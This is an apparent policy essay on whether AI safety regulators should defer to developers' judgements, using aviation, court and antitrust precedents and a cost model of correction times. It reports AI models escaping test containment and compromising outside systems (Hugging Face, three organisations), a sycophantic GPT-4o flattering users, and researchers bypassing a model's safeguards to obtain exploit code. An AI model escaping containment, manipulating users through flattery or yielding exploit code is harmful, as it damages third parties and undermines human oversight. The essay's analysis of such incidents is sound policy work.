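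Holden Karnofsky, who helped design Anthropic's original safety framework, said that it had created "an enormous amount of pressure to declare our systems lack relevant capabilities", because admitting to a dangerous capability could have forced a ruinous slowdown while competitors kept building. He did not believe that Anthropic had made unreasonable calls as a result. Gallagher quotes him in *AI companies are testing the limits of their own safety commitments*.

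In February 2026, Anthropic dropped its central commitment to pause development if it could not meet its safety thresholds. Its chief scientist, Jared Kaplan, said the company couldn't make unilateral commitments while competitors were "blazing ahead". The decision may have been right for Anthropic, but the public lost a safeguard because of what other companies were doing, with no new evidence that Anthropic's models were safer.

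Gallagher, who writes for the Midas Project, a watchdog group, also describes cases in which companies kept a rule but interpreted it in their own favor. In August 2025, Elon Musk's company xAI published a framework that barred it from deploying a model that lied more than 50 percent of the time on one test. A week later it released a model that lied 71.9 percent of the time, saying that the limit did not apply to a model designed for coding.

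OpenAI's case is less clear. In February 2026 it released GPT-5.3-Codex, the first model it had rated "High" for cybersecurity capability. Critics thought OpenAI's framework required safeguards against misalignment for a model with this rating. OpenAI replied that the wording was ambiguous, and that the safeguards were meant only for models that could also act on their own over long periods, an ability it had no robust way to measure. No independent body could settle the question before the release. A regulator that routinely accepted OpenAI's interpretation would have found no breach when it checked whether the company had followed its procedures.

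### The Hugging Face incident and OpenAI's pauses

In July 2026, OpenAI models left a test environment and compromised part of Hugging Face's infrastructure. Hugging Face was not involved in the test and had no say in OpenAI's precautions. Apollo Research notes that the incident happened well before development ended, so testing the final version of a model could not have caught it. A board that first saw the model 45 days before release would also have been too late.

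OpenAI's staff had the information cited as a reason to trust developers, but they still misjudged how well the test environment would contain the models. A regulator might have made the same mistake. But the decision to run the test was itself a safety decision, and some of the harm fell on a company outside OpenAI.

OpenAI also showed that it was willing to pause training. According to Axios's *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules...* (August 2026), it announced on August 18 a two-week pause of some reinforcement learning, a form of training by trial and reward. OpenAI later reported in *Managing frontier AI risk* that it had paused training and evaluation of its most capable models from September 20 to October 1, after a research model gained limited internet access. It now trains its frontier models without live internet access and uses its strongest models to continually test the containment.

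These pauses are evidence of caution. Eleven days without frontier training sets back a company in a race, and a developer that cared only about getting ahead would have looked for a less disruptive response. Anthropic showed similar restraint in April, when it limited its Mythos model to selected organisations. However, OpenAI's September pause followed a second containment failure, two months after the first had harmed another company. OpenAI also decided itself when it was safe to resume, and outsiders had little way to judge whether eleven days was enough.

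### Boeing and the 737 MAX

American aviation has a much longer record of a regulator relying on a company's expertise. The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) has never had enough engineers to check every part of every aircraft, and the law lets it delegate the work. From 2009, a unit inside Boeing certified on the FAA's behalf that Boeing's designs met federal rules. Boeing employed the unit's roughly 1,500 members, and a few dozen FAA staff oversaw them. For years the results looked excellent. Between the spring of 2009 and the autumn of 2018, one passenger died in an accident on a scheduled US airline.

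Airbus launched a more fuel-efficient version of its best-selling aircraft in December 2010, and Boeing responded in 2011 with the 737 MAX, an update of a 1960s design. Airlines wanted their pilots to need little retraining, and Boeing promised Southwest Airlines a $1 million discount per aircraft if the FAA required simulator training. The new engines changed how the aircraft handled, so Boeing added software called MCAS that could automatically push the nose down based on a single sensor's reading. During development, Boeing made MCAS much more powerful, and key FAA officials did not learn of the change.

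On October 29, 2018, a Lion Air 737 MAX crashed off Indonesia after a faulty sensor reading repeatedly triggered MCAS, killing 189 people. The FAA told pilots how to respond and let the aircraft keep flying while Boeing worked on a fix. In December, FAA analysts estimated that the fleet could suffer about 15 more fatal crashes over its lifetime without a fix. On March 10, 2019, an Ethiopian Airlines 737 MAX crashed, killing 157 people. The FAA grounded the aircraft three days later, after most other countries had done so.

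The Joint Authorities Technical Review, a panel from the FAA, NASA and nine foreign regulators, reported in October 2019 that FAA staff had known too little about MCAS to assess it independently. The House Transportation Committee's final report of September 2020 described a 2012 simulator test in which a Boeing pilot took more than ten seconds to react to MCAS and judged the result "catastrophic". Boeing had assumed pilots would react within four seconds. Four Boeing employees authorised to act for the FAA knew of the result, but none told the agency. In a 2016 internal survey, 39 percent of the authorised employees who responded reported perceiving potential undue pressure.

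Not every inquiry blamed delegation. A committee appointed by the Transportation Department concluded in January 2020 that the system was basically sound and recommended improvements. Boeing admitted in a January 2021 settlement with the Justice Department that two of its pilots had deceived the FAA about MCAS.

Congress passed the Aircraft Certification, Safety, and Accountability Act as part of a spending bill that became law on December 27, 2020, about 26 months after the first crash. The act kept delegation but changed its terms. The FAA must now approve the people who act on its behalf inside a manufacturer, and companies face penalties for interfering with their work. Manufacturers must disclose safety-critical information, and the FAA must check their assumptions about how pilots will behave before delegating findings on certain critical design features. Congress had earlier expanded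 delegation in a law signed on October 5, 2018, 24 days before the Lion Air crash.

AI developers resemble Boeing in that they know far more than their regulators, face strong rivals and employ the people who check their work. In other respects Boeing was easier to trust. The FAA set the acceptable frequency of catastrophic failures and had to approve the aircraft before airlines could carry passengers on it. Boeing's engineers could also draw on well-understood physics and decades of accident reports. Everyone knows who built an aircraft that crashes, whereas investigators may never find out which AI model helped a criminal break into a hospital's computers. Boeing therefore took the risk even though it had good reason to expect that it would face consequences for its mistakes.

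AI regulators have one advantage over the FAA in checking a company's safety results. The FAA cannot build a second aircraft to check Boeing's results, but an examiner with access to a model can copy it and rerun a developer's test within days.

### Which parts of a safety decision deserve weight

Ziosi and colleagues assign a developer's result and its criterion to separate stages of risk management. This distinction helps to show where the developer's expertise matters.

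The developer is well placed to measure figures such as the 14 networks and to explain how the test worked and what the model's safeguards can block, so the board has good reason to give these facts weight. But the 737 MAX failed because of a wrong assumption about a fact of this kind, the time pilots took to react, and Boeing had a test result that contradicted it. The board should therefore ask for unfavourable as well as favourable results, question the engineers who produced them, and repeat some of the tests. If the developer refuses, the board should give its measurements much less weight.

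Predicting what would happen after release requires knowing about more than the model. To estimate how many real companies would suffer break-ins, the board needs to know how criminals choose targets and how quickly hospitals repair their systems. The developer may know less about this than a government cybersecurity agency or the hospitals themselves. The board should weigh the developer's forecast alongside theirs.

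Setting the cutoff at 20 is a judgement about how much danger other people should accept, and knowing how the model works does not qualify a developer to make that judgement for them. DeepMind has taken a similar view, describing whether a harm is severe as "the purview of society" in a passage that the safety case reviewers quote. If the board thinks the cutoff should be 10, the developer's preference for 20 gives it no reason to change its mind. The developer could still persuade the board with facts, for example by showing that a cutoff of 10 would also block models that hospitals need to defend themselves.

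## Does the legislature's power to correct mistakes favour deference?

A developer's knowledge gives the board good reason to accept the developer's measurements but little reason to accept its cutoff. The case for accepting the cutoff therefore depends on the third premise, that a legislature can correct the regulator's mistakes. If Congress can lower the cutoff later, the board might accept a cutoff of 20 even though its own engineers would have chosen 10. American judges have long reasoned this way about their own mistakes.

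### Why courts keep rulings they think are wrong

Courts usually follow their earlier decisions, a practice called *stare decisis*. Justice Louis Brandeis explained when they should in his dissent in the U.S. Supreme Court case *Burnet v. Coronado Oil & Gas Co.* (1932). Oklahoma had leased an oil company land that it held to support its schools, and the federal government taxed the company's profits. The Court held the tax unconstitutional because a ten-year-old precedent required that result. Brandeis thought the precedent was wrong and wanted to overrule it, but he accepted that judges should normally leave a settled rule alone, because it is usually more important for a rule to be settled than to be correct. He thought this was commonly true even of serious errors, "provided correction can be had by legislation".

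Rulings on the federal Constitution did not meet that condition, because Congress cannot reverse them with an ordinary statute. Brandeis called legislative correction in such cases "practically impossible". He counted only two constitutional amendments that had reversed Supreme Court decisions, and one of them, which allowed a federal income tax, had taken 18 years of campaigning. He concluded that the Court should correct its own constitutional mistakes.

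Brandeis treated ease of correction as a matter of degree. He thought that Britain's highest court could follow its precedents strictly because Parliament could promptly fix any error. He also thought precedents deserved more respect in states whose constitutions were easy to change. New Yorkers, for example, had amended theirs within three years of an unpopular ruling in 1911.

So the argument requires a legal power of correction that also works in practice. Constitutional amendment has always been a lawful way to reverse the Supreme Court on the Constitution, but Brandeis gave it almost no weight because it hardly ever worked. The same condition should apply to AI, so "can" in the third premise has to mean that a legislature is reasonably likely to act in time.

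The U.S. Supreme Court applied this argument in *Kimble v. Marvel Entertainment, LLC* (2015), a case about a toy. In 1990 Stephen Kimble patented a device that lets children shoot foam string from their palms like Spider-Man. After a lawsuit, Marvel's predecessor agreed to pay him 3 percent of sales, with no end date. Marvel later discovered a 1964 ruling that barred royalties on sales made after a patent expires, and went to court to confirm that it could stop paying when Kimble's patent expired in 2010.

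The justices saw no error in the economic criticism of the 1964 rule, but they kept the rule. Justice Elena Kagan wrote for the majority that critics could take their objections to Congress, which "can correct any mistake it sees". In the half-century since the rule was made, Congress had repeatedly amended the patent laws but had declined to pass bills that would have replaced the rule.

Justice Samuel Alito replied for the three dissenters that this silence proved little. Legislators have time for only some bills, and a bill must pass both chambers and usually win 60 votes in the Senate to end debate. A majority of legislators might dislike a ruling and still never change it.

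### Why the reasoning transfers badly to a safety regulator

*Stare decisis* concerns a court's own earlier ruling, which people may have relied on. The nearest equivalent would be a board that has approved several models under a cutoff of 20 and now thinks 10 would be better. The board might keep 20 because developers have planned around it and Congress can change it. But for the same reasons, it would keep a cutoff of 10 that it had come to think too strict. These reasons don't support adopting a developer's number in the first place.

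Waiting for Congress also did fairly little harm in Kimble's case. The 1964 rule cost people money, but Kagan pointed out that companies could often arrange their contracts to avoid it, for instance by spreading payments for the patent period over more years. But a hospital cannot use a contract to avoid a break-in by strangers.

Brandeis also thought that a ruling on a question of fact deserved less loyalty than a ruling on a point of law, because the earlier court might have had poor evidence or conditions might have changed. This counts against the borrowed argument, since safety decisions depend heavily on such facts. If somebody finds a way to get more out of the model next month, the score of 14 will be out of date, and the board would gain little by treating the matter as settled.

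### Easterbrook's case for tolerating wrongful permissions

A related argument for restraint comes from antitrust law, which governs monopolies and agreements between competitors. In *Limits of Antitrust*, Easterbrook (1984) argued that judges often cannot tell harmful business practices from useful ones. According to Truth on the Market's *‘The Limits of Antitrust’ by Frank Easterbrook*, he proposed that the law should minimise the sum of the harm from bad practices that go unpunished, the loss from good practices that judges forbid or deter, and the expense of running the system. Where judges are unsure, Easterbrook thought, "errors on the side of excusing questionable practices are preferable".

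His main reason was that the harm from wrongly forbidding a practice tends to last longer than the harm from wrongly permitting one. When a court forbids a useful practice, it creates a precedent, so every other company has to avoid the practice too, and the public may lose the benefit for good. The damage from wrongly permitting a monopoly tends to shrink, because the monopolist's high prices attract competitors, who bring the prices down.

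The history of antitrust gives this some support. In 1911 the Supreme Court banned manufacturers from setting minimum retail prices for their goods, and it did not lift the ban until 2007, after decades of criticism from economists. Yet the Court feels relatively free to overrule itself in antitrust cases, as Justice Kagan noted in *Kimble*.

Competition corrects a monopoly because the victims are customers who can buy elsewhere. If the model in the example helps criminals break into a hospital, the hospital cannot stop the harm by switching to another model, because it never bought the first one. A competitor that enters the market with a similar model gives the criminals a second supplier, and they will prefer whichever model is better at breaking into networks.

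Markets discourage some accidents. If a model deletes its users' files, its developer will lose users and want to fix it. Publicity and lawsuits can have a similar effect when the victims aren't users, if someone can trace the harm to the model. But Easterbrook's mechanism works best when the victims are paying customers, and the disasters that frontier AI laws address mostly harm other people.

The effects of a wrongful block may also end sooner in AI than in antitrust, because a refusal might cover only one model, while an antitrust precedent binds every company. The developer could add safeguards and apply again, or the board could approve a better model a few months later. A general cutoff would last longer and affect every developer, so Easterbrook's warning applies more strongly to a regulator's standards than to its decisions about single models.

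### Courts defer to public bodies

A developer wants the board to accept the developer's judgement, and the closest legal parallel is a court accepting an agency's. For forty years after *Chevron* (1984), federal judges accepted an agency's reasonable reading of an unclear statute. In *Statutory Default Rules* (2008), the Harvard law professor Einer Elhauge explains this deference more by politics than by expertise. He argues that because agencies answer to elected politicians, their decisions are a fairly good guide to what the current political system would enact. He finds that courts deferred less to agency decisions that were less exposed to political influence.

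A developer answers to its owners and customers. The president cannot dismiss its chief executive, and no congressional committee controls its budget. If Elhauge is right about why courts deferred to agencies, regulators have little reason to give similar deference to a developer's view of acceptable risk, because that view is poor evidence of what elected representatives would accept.

*Skidmore*, the 1944 case behind the grade of review called weight for reasons, illustrates the difference. Employees of the meatpacker Swift wanted overtime pay for nights they had spent on its premises in case of a fire. The Supreme Court told the lower courts to consider the opinion of the federal official who administered the wage law. Swift also had an opinion on whether waiting counted as work, but Swift would have to pay if it did. A developer defending its cutoff is in Swift's position. The board should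 listen to the developer's reasons, as a court listens to any party's, but give them no extra weight because they come from the developer.

Courts have since become less willing to defer even to agencies. In *Loper Bright Enterprises v. Raimondo* (2024), fishing companies challenged a rule that made them pay for observers on their boats, and the Supreme Court overruled *Chevron*. Judges must now decide for themselves what a statute means. They may still learn from an agency's reasoning, as in *Skidmore*, and they must respect any discretion that the statute gives the agency.

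Kagan dissented, partly because Congress could have abolished *Chevron* deference whenever it liked. That argument had helped persuade the Court to keep the patent rule in *Kimble*, but the Court overruled *Chevron* anyway. So even in its own field, the argument from legislative correction is only one consideration among several, and a majority sufficiently convinced of a mistake may correct it without waiting for Congress.

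Some supporters of the decision argue that Congress's power to legislate is a reason to defer less. *Loper Bright's Penalty-Default Rule*, from the conservative advocacy group Americans for Prosperity Foundation, argues that Congress will have to write more specific statutes now that judges no longer defer to agencies' readings of vague ones. The group welcomes this because it makes elected representatives take responsibility for the law.

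*Loper Bright* concerns the meaning of statutes, and courts still give agencies considerable room on technical facts. The ruling is therefore no reason for a safety regulator to distrust a developer's test results. It is more relevant to the interpretation of phrases such as "adequate precautions" in the FRONTIER Act. If a judge need not accept an agency's reading of such a phrase, the agency has even less reason to accept a reading from the company it regulates.

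### A statute can correct either mistake

The legislature's power to correct mistakes does not favour deference, because Congress can reverse a wrongful block as well as a wrongful permission. An overcautious official could argue just as well that, because regulators make mistakes and legislatures can correct them, the board should block anything doubtful and leave Congress to permit it.

Defenders of deference might offer two other arguments, but neither depends on the legislature's power to correct mistakes. The first is that the developer knows more than the board, which may be true. The second is that people in a free society may do what the law does not forbid, so a regulator in doubt should allow the release. This is a serious principle, but it has less force once a legislature has given a board the power to block releases, because the legislature has then already decided that some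 models need an official's judgement.

A more promising answer is that legislatures notice a disaster sooner than they notice the benefits lost when a regulator blocks an AI system. Wrongful blocks might then last longer than wrongful permissions, which would be a reason to prefer permission.

But a developer always notices when a regulator blocks it, and can hire lobbyists to complain about what it has lost, whereas a clinic whose records are stolen may never learn that an AI model was involved. It is not obvious which mistake Congress would hear about first, and the argument that legislative correction favours deference depends on how much longer one mistake would take to correct than the other.

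### How correction times affect the decision

A simple model shows how much the difference matters. Suppose the board can either let the release go ahead, as the developer wants, or block it. The better choice depends on five quantities:

- q is the probability that the model is unsafe, so that the board ought to block it.
- h is the harm that an unsafe model does in each month after release.
- b is the benefit that people lose in each month that the board blocks a safe model.
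- Tp is the number of months before somebody corrects a wrongful permission.
- Tb is the number of months before somebody corrects a wrongful block.

If the board permits the release, it makes a mistake with probability q, and the mistake costs h a month for Tp months. The expected cost is q·h·Tp. If the board blocks the release, it makes a mistake with probability 1 − q, and the expected cost is (1 − q)·b·Tb. The board should let the developer's decision stand if

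q·h·Tp < (1 − q)·b·Tb

When the two correction times are equal, they cancel, leaving q·h < (1 − q)·b. This inequality expresses the symmetry objection mathematically, because the choice is the same whether the legislature corrects every mistake in two months or in ten years.

To illustrate with invented figures, let q be 0.1, h be $30 million a month and b be $5 million a month. If either mistake would last 24 months, permitting the release has an expected cost of 0.1 × 30 × 24 = $72 million and blocking it has an expected cost of 0.9 × 5 × 24 = $108 million, so the board should defer. Suppose instead that a blocked developer could get relief in six months, while a wrongful permission would still last 24. The expected cost of blocking falls to 0.9 × 5 × 6 = $27 million, so the board should block, even though the model is just as dangerous as before.

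The inequality also implies that the board should block when the probability of danger is above b·Tb ÷ (h·Tp + b·Tb). The table gives this threshold for four pairs of correction times, with the same values of h and b.

| Tp (months) | Tb (months) | Expected cost of permitting, q = 0.1 | Expected cost of blocking, q = 0.1 | Better choice | Block if q is above |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 24 | 24 | $72 million | $108 million | Permit | 14% |
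| 24 | 6 | $72 million | $27 million | Block | 4% |
| 6 | 24 | $18 million | $108 million | Permit | 40% |
| 2 | 2 | $6 million | $9 million | Permit | 14% |

Easterbrook's view of antitrust resembles the case in which a wrongful permission lasts six months and a wrongful block lasts 24 months. In that case the board should tolerate a probability of danger as high as 40 percent. Easterbrook prefers permission because he believes that markets correct wrongful permissions quickly and courts correct wrongful blocks slowly. Someone who believes that wrongful permissions of AI systems would take longer to correct than wrongful blocks should prefer blocking.

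One reason to expect wrongful blocks to be corrected sooner than wrongful permissions is that blocks are easier to challenge in court. A developer can sue as soon as the board blocks its model, and since *Loper Bright* a judge will not defer to the board's reading of its own powers. A hospital that fears a future break-in would usually struggle to challenge the board's decision to permit a model, because federal courts require a concrete injury. Judges could therefore lift some wrongful blocks before Congress considers them.

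Fast correction helps the case for deference in one way. When both mistakes last 24 months, the board's best choice without further information has an expected cost of $72 million, so a perfect review of the model would be worth up to $72 million. When both last two months, the same review would be worth at most $6 million. If the review cost $10 million, the board should therefore carry it out only in the slow case. A regulator that can count on quick correction of both mistakes can reasonably examine less, and with these figures it should then let the developer proceed. But this argument requires correction within weeks or a few months, which a legislature's legal power to act does not guarantee.

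Much also depends on whose estimate of q, the probability of danger, the board uses. With correction times of 24 and six months, the board should block if q is above 4 percent. If the developer puts q at 3 percent and the board's engineers put it at 10 percent, the board's choice depends entirely on whom it believes. If it uses the developer's estimate, it is already deferring to the developer.

The model leaves out a good deal. It assumes that harm arrives at a steady rate and stops once the mistake is corrected, which would not be true of an AI system with published weights. It also has to count only the harms and benefits that the AI system adds. If a competitor already sells an equally capable system, blocking this one prevents less harm and also deprives users of less.

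### Decisions that prompt a legislature to respond

If legislatures correct some mistakes more readily than others, a decision-maker could use this deliberately. *Preference-Eliciting Statutory Default Rules* (Elhauge 2002) develops this idea for judges applying an unclear statute. *Preference-Estimating Statutory Default Rules* (Elhauge 2002) sets out the underlying aim, which is to minimise the expected dissatisfaction of "enactable preferences", the preferences that the legislative process would turn into law if it took up the question. Elhauge argues that a judge should normally estimate these preferences and follow the estimate, but when it is very uncertain, should sometimes choose the reading that is more likely to make the legislature respond.

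Suppose a judge thinks there is a 55 percent chance that Congress would prefer reading A and a 45 percent chance that it would prefer reading B. If the judge wrongly chooses A, Congress will correct the mistake only 10 percent of the time, because the people who lose have no lobby. If the judge wrongly chooses B, Congress will correct it 80 percent of the time, because the losers are well organised. Choosing A therefore has a 0.55 + 0.45 × 0.1, or about 60 percent, chance of producing the law that Congress wants. Choosing B has a 0.45 + 0.55 × 0.8, or 89 percent, chance. The judge should choose B, even though Congress is more likely to prefer A.

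If Congress would correct either mistake 80 percent of the time, A would be slightly better, at 91 percent compared with 89. This is why Elhauge requires a "significant differential likelihood of legislative correction". He too thinks the mere possibility of correction is not enough.

He thinks this explains why judges read unclear criminal statutes in favour of defendants. Prosecutors can ask Congress to change a lenient reading, but defendants have little hope of persuading it to change a harsh one. His other examples include the June 2006 case *Hamdan*, in which the Supreme Court read federal law in favour of prisoners at Guantanamo Bay. Congress passed a statute on their trials within four months.

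The idea could favour the board blocking the model. A blocked developer would go straight to Congress, which would then have to decide how much risk to accept. If the board allowed the release, Congress might hear nothing until someone was seriously harmed. So if developers have much better access to legislators than potential victims do, the legislature's power to correct mistakes is a reason to decide against the developer in doubtful cases.

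A block can also lead to a better law than either side had proposed. In *TVA v. Hill* (1978), the Supreme Court stopped a nearly finished dam in Tennessee because it threatened the snail darter, a small endangered fish. Within five months, Congress had created a committee that could exempt important projects from the Endangered Species Act. But the committee refused to exempt the dam, and Congress then exempted it anyway in an unrelated spending bill. In *Preferences, Laws, and Default Rules*, a review of Elhauge's book, Garrett doubts that the Court's choice of how to read the Act prompted Congress's response, since both the majority and the dissent had openly called on Congress to act.

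### Limits on Elhauge's rule

Garrett notes that Elhauge sets two further conditions. The legislature's preferences must be unclear, and any harm done before it acts must be acceptable. If Congress had set the cutoff at 20, the board could not block a model that scored 14 just to make Congress reconsider. Nor should it block a model that hospitals urgently needed to defend themselves.

A board that is unsure what Congress wants may do better to choose a moderate reading of the statute than to provoke Congress. Elhauge gives an example of a statute with three possible readings. The right-wing reading has a 40 percent chance of being the one the legislature would enact, the left-wing reading a 35 percent chance and the moderate reading a 25 percent chance. He argues that the judge should choose the moderate reading, although it is the least likely to be right, because it is never very far wrong.

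The same could be true of a conditional release. Suppose those percentages are the chances that Congress would want an unrestricted release (40%), a ban (35%) or a release to vetted customers only (25%), and count one unit of dissatisfaction for each step between what the board does and what Congress would want. The expected dissatisfaction is 0.25 × 1 + 0.35 × 2 = 0.95 for an unrestricted release, 0.25 × 1 + 0.40 × 2 = 1.05 for a ban, and 0.40 × 1 + 0.35 × 1 = 0.75 for a release to vetted customers. The board can therefore choose the vetted release without intending to annoy anyone.

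Elhauge also rejects a rule of reading every unclear statute against interest groups. Such a rule would apply even where the legislature was unlikely to respond, and it would take sides in disputes that the political process is supposed to settle.

Elhauge had developed the objection earlier, in *Does Interest Group Theory Justify More Intrusive Judicial Review?* (1991). He accepts that small groups with a lot at stake organise more easily than large groups whose members each have a little at stake, because each member of a large group can leave the work to others. But to call a group's influence excessive, someone must first decide how much influence it should have, and people disagree about that for political reasons. Organised groups can also influence courts, so moving decisions to judges may not help.

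A developer's skill at lobbying is therefore not in itself a reason for a safety regulator to block its model. The regulator would need some reason to think that blocking the model would prompt a response that permitting it would not.

Elhauge's aim also differs from a safety regulator's. He measures success by whether the law ends up matching what the political process would enact. If the board correctly blocked a dangerous model and Congress then overrode the block under pressure from the developer, the result would be a success by his measure, because the enactable preference had become law. Under the inequality above, it would be a wrongful permission. An agency required by statute to prevent catastrophes cannot adopt Elhauge's aim without changing its job.

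### Could a regulator use the technique?

Garrett objects that judges cannot do what Elhauge asks. They would have to estimate the chance that Congress would correct each possible mistake, which means judging the relative power of interest groups. Elhauge uses correction rates of 60 to 90 percent in an example, but he claims no empirical support for them and Garrett finds none. She also doubts that a trial about one dispute would produce enough evidence to show whether waiting would cause large or irreversible harm.

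A regulator would do somewhat better on the last point. Its staff could study the whole industry, hold hearings and follow bills through Congress. A single agency would also avoid the problem, which Garrett takes from the legal scholar Adrian Vermeule, that only some judges would adopt the method. But the agency's staff could still badly misjudge what Congress would do, and the agency depends on Congress for its budget and existence. Legislators might abolish an agency that set out to provoke them.

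In the United States, a board that blocked a model to attract legislators' attention would probably lose in court if its statute told it to assess risk. The Supreme Court held in *Motor Vehicle Manufacturers Association v. State Farm* (1983) that an agency may not base a decision on factors Congress did not intend it to consider. Hiding the motive would also be risky. In 2019 the Court rejected the Commerce Department's official reason for adding a citizenship question to the census because the evidence showed it was contrived.

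The board can still use part of Elhauge's idea lawfully. If the evidence leaves it almost evenly divided, and its statute allows it to consider how long a mistake would last, it can give weight to the fact that only one side could appeal quickly. It can state this among its reasons, and Congress can respond if it disagrees.

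## What changes when a deployment cannot be undone?

The inequality with correction times assumes that harm stops once somebody corrects the mistake. For an AI model, whether it stops depends on how the developer released the model.

A model is easiest to withdraw when only the developer's own staff use it, harder when selected partners have access or the public uses it through the developer's servers, and hardest when its weights are published.

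| Deployment | Who can withdraw it | How fast | What remains afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Internal use | Developer | Seconds to hours | Damage already done outside the company |
| Selected partners | Developer, sometimes on a government's order | Hours | Damage already done, and whatever partners learned by using the model |
| Public access through the developer's servers | Developer, sometimes on a government's order | Hours to days | Damage already done, copied outputs, and users who depend on the model |
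| Open weights | Nobody | Never, though a company can stop using its own copy | Every copy, and everything people can still do with it |

This ranking assumes that the developer keeps control of the weights. A thief who copies them can run the model anywhere, so a theft can make any of the first three deployments as permanent as the fourth. A board that relies on a developer's power to withdraw a model therefore also relies on the developer's security.

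### Internal use and selected partners

OpenAI's central halt system shows that a developer can end internal use of a model within seconds. But a model can do damage before anyone gives the order, as OpenAI's models did at Hugging Face, and switching it off doesn't undo damage to other people's computers. Alspach (2026) reports in *5 Things To Know On Anthropic Claude Autonomous Hack* that Claude models reached the real systems of three organisations during tests that Anthropic had meant to isolate.

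Anthropic chose the second kind of deployment for Mythos Preview, a model unusually good at finding and exploiting software flaws. On April 7, 2026, it announced that it would give the model only to partners in a programme called Project Glasswing. Anthropic wanted to give the software industry time to prepare, Willison (2026) explained in *Anthropic’s Project Glasswing—restricting Claude Mythos to security researchers—sounds necessary to me*.

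According to Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026), roughly 50 initial partners used the model to search their own code and found more than 10,000 serious flaws. On June 2, Anthropic announced it was adding about 150 organisations.

A developer can cut off one partner's access to the model without affecting the rest, and it knows who to ask if something goes wrong. But it cannot take back what a partner has learned. A list of unrepaired flaws, for example, stays dangerous until somebody repairs them, even if the partner loses access to the model.

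### Public access through the developer's servers

In April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, then the default model for most ChatGPT users, and had to withdraw it within days because it had made the model sycophantic. The model flattered people, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse.

OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes how the company withdrew the update. OpenAI finished rolling it out on Friday, April 25, and by Sunday it was clear that the model was misbehaving. Late that night, OpenAI changed the model's standing instructions, which removed much of the problem. On Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours.

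Some of OpenAI's expert testers had said before the release that the model felt slightly off. OpenAI released it anyway because its formal evaluations looked good and the users in a small trial liked the update. None of the evaluations it used to approve releases measured sycophancy. A regulator that deferred to OpenAI would have made the same mistake, but the mistake would have lasted less than a week.

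The rollback could not help anyone who had already acted on the model's bad advice. It was also quick partly because the fault was easy to see, since millions of people use ChatGPT and flattery shows up in ordinary conversation. If a model were helping a few dozen criminals break into hospitals, its developer might take months to notice, far longer than the 24 hours needed to replace it.

Users can also make a model harder to withdraw. OpenAI removed GPT-4o from ChatGPT when it launched GPT-5 on August 7, 2025. Users protested, and by the following Tuesday OpenAI had restored it, according to SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI restores GPT-4o access in ChatGPT after user complaints* (2025). OpenAI (2026) explained that some paying customers wanted more time to move their work to a new model and preferred GPT-4o's warmth.

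OpenAI retired GPT-4o from ChatGPT on February 13, 2026, six months after its first attempt. By then only 0.1 percent of users chose the model on a given day, but some still objected. Fortune (2026) reported that when Altman appeared on a live podcast that month, a host said thousands of messages about GPT-4o were arriving in the chat.

OpenAI was replacing an old product, and it might have ignored the protests if it had thought GPT-4o was dangerous. But many safety problems are less clear-cut. A developer with weak evidence that a popular model is causing harm would have to weigh that evidence against the certainty that withdrawing the model would anger customers.

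Withdrawing a model also doesn't erase what other developers have copied from it. In distillation, a developer sends another company's model huge numbers of questions and trains its own model on the answers. The House Homeland Security Committee (2026), in a joint report with the House's select committee on the Chinese Communist Party, cites federal findings that major Chinese developers did this to American models through proxy networks and fraudulent accounts. If the American developers withdrew those models, the Chinese developers would still have the models they had trained on the answers.

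### The US government's order of June 2026

A government can also force a developer to withdraw a model, even without a law written for the purpose. On June 9, 2026, Anthropic released two versions of a new model. Fable 5 had strong safeguards and was for general use, while Mythos 5 had fewer and went only to Glasswing partners. Three days later, Anthropic received a Commerce Department letter that barred foreign nationals from using either version, according to its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026). The ban also covered people inside the United States, including Anthropic's own employees, who were neither citizens nor lawful permanent residents.

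Anthropic had no reliable way to check users' nationality in real time, so it switched off both models for everyone. They were off by midnight, according to the R Street Institute, a Washington think tank.

The department used an "is informed" letter, which tells a single company that it needs a licence for certain exports. Such a letter takes effect at once, without public consultation. Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) identifies the two provisions the letter cited. One, in the Export Control Reform Act of 2018, allows interim controls on emerging technologies essential to national security. The other is a regulation on exports that might reach military intelligence services in countries such as China and Russia.

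It is doubtful whether either provision covers a customer who types a question into a website. The department had advised companies since 2009 that remote use of software is not an export, and the House had passed a bill in January 2026 to bring remote access under export controls. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* calls the order's legal backing "novel and uncertain". On June 23, an Anthropic customer with employees in Canada sued to have the order struck down.

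The two sides also disputed the facts, as Rozenshtein describes in *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (2026). Amazon researchers had bypassed Fable's safeguards and got the model to identify several software flaws and, in one case, to write code showing how to exploit a flaw. David Sacks, a former White House adviser on AI, said that the government had asked Anthropic to fix the weakness or pull the model and that Anthropic had refused. Anthropic considered the finding minor. Its *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) reports that every other model the company later tested, including some much weaker ones, could produce the same exploit code.

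On June 26 the government let some American organisations use Mythos 5 again. It lifted the controls on both models on June 30, after Anthropic agreed to conditions that included proactively detecting and addressing security risks, according to the German broadcaster DW. Access returned the next day. By then Anthropic had added a filter that blocked Amazon's technique in over 99 percent of cases but also flagged harmless programming requests more often.

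If Anthropic's tests are right, the order was a wrongful block, because it took away abilities that anyone could get from other models. But Anthropic had a commercial interest in that finding, and the order did lead it to fix a real weakness.

The order lasted 18 days, and Congress played no part in starting or ending it. The withdrawal was quick because one company controlled the servers the model ran on and an agency was willing to stretch its powers. A clear statute would have given the agency's action a firmer legal basis. Anthropic itself said that the government should be able to block unsafe deployments through a fair and transparent statutory process.

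Even a short block does some irreversible harm. Constantin (2026), in *Early users of Anthropic’s Mythos still have access after US order*, reports that ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency, lost access, while some early testers, including Cisco, kept the older Mythos Preview. Companies that had built Fable into their products faced interruptions. They could switch to another model, but Greenberg Traurig, in *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5*, advised them to check first whether customer contracts or industry rules required a review.

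### Open weights

The R Street Institute objects that export controls work only where there is a physical chokepoint, but Anthropic's servers turned out to be a very effective one. The objection is much stronger against controls on open weights, because no single company runs all the copies.

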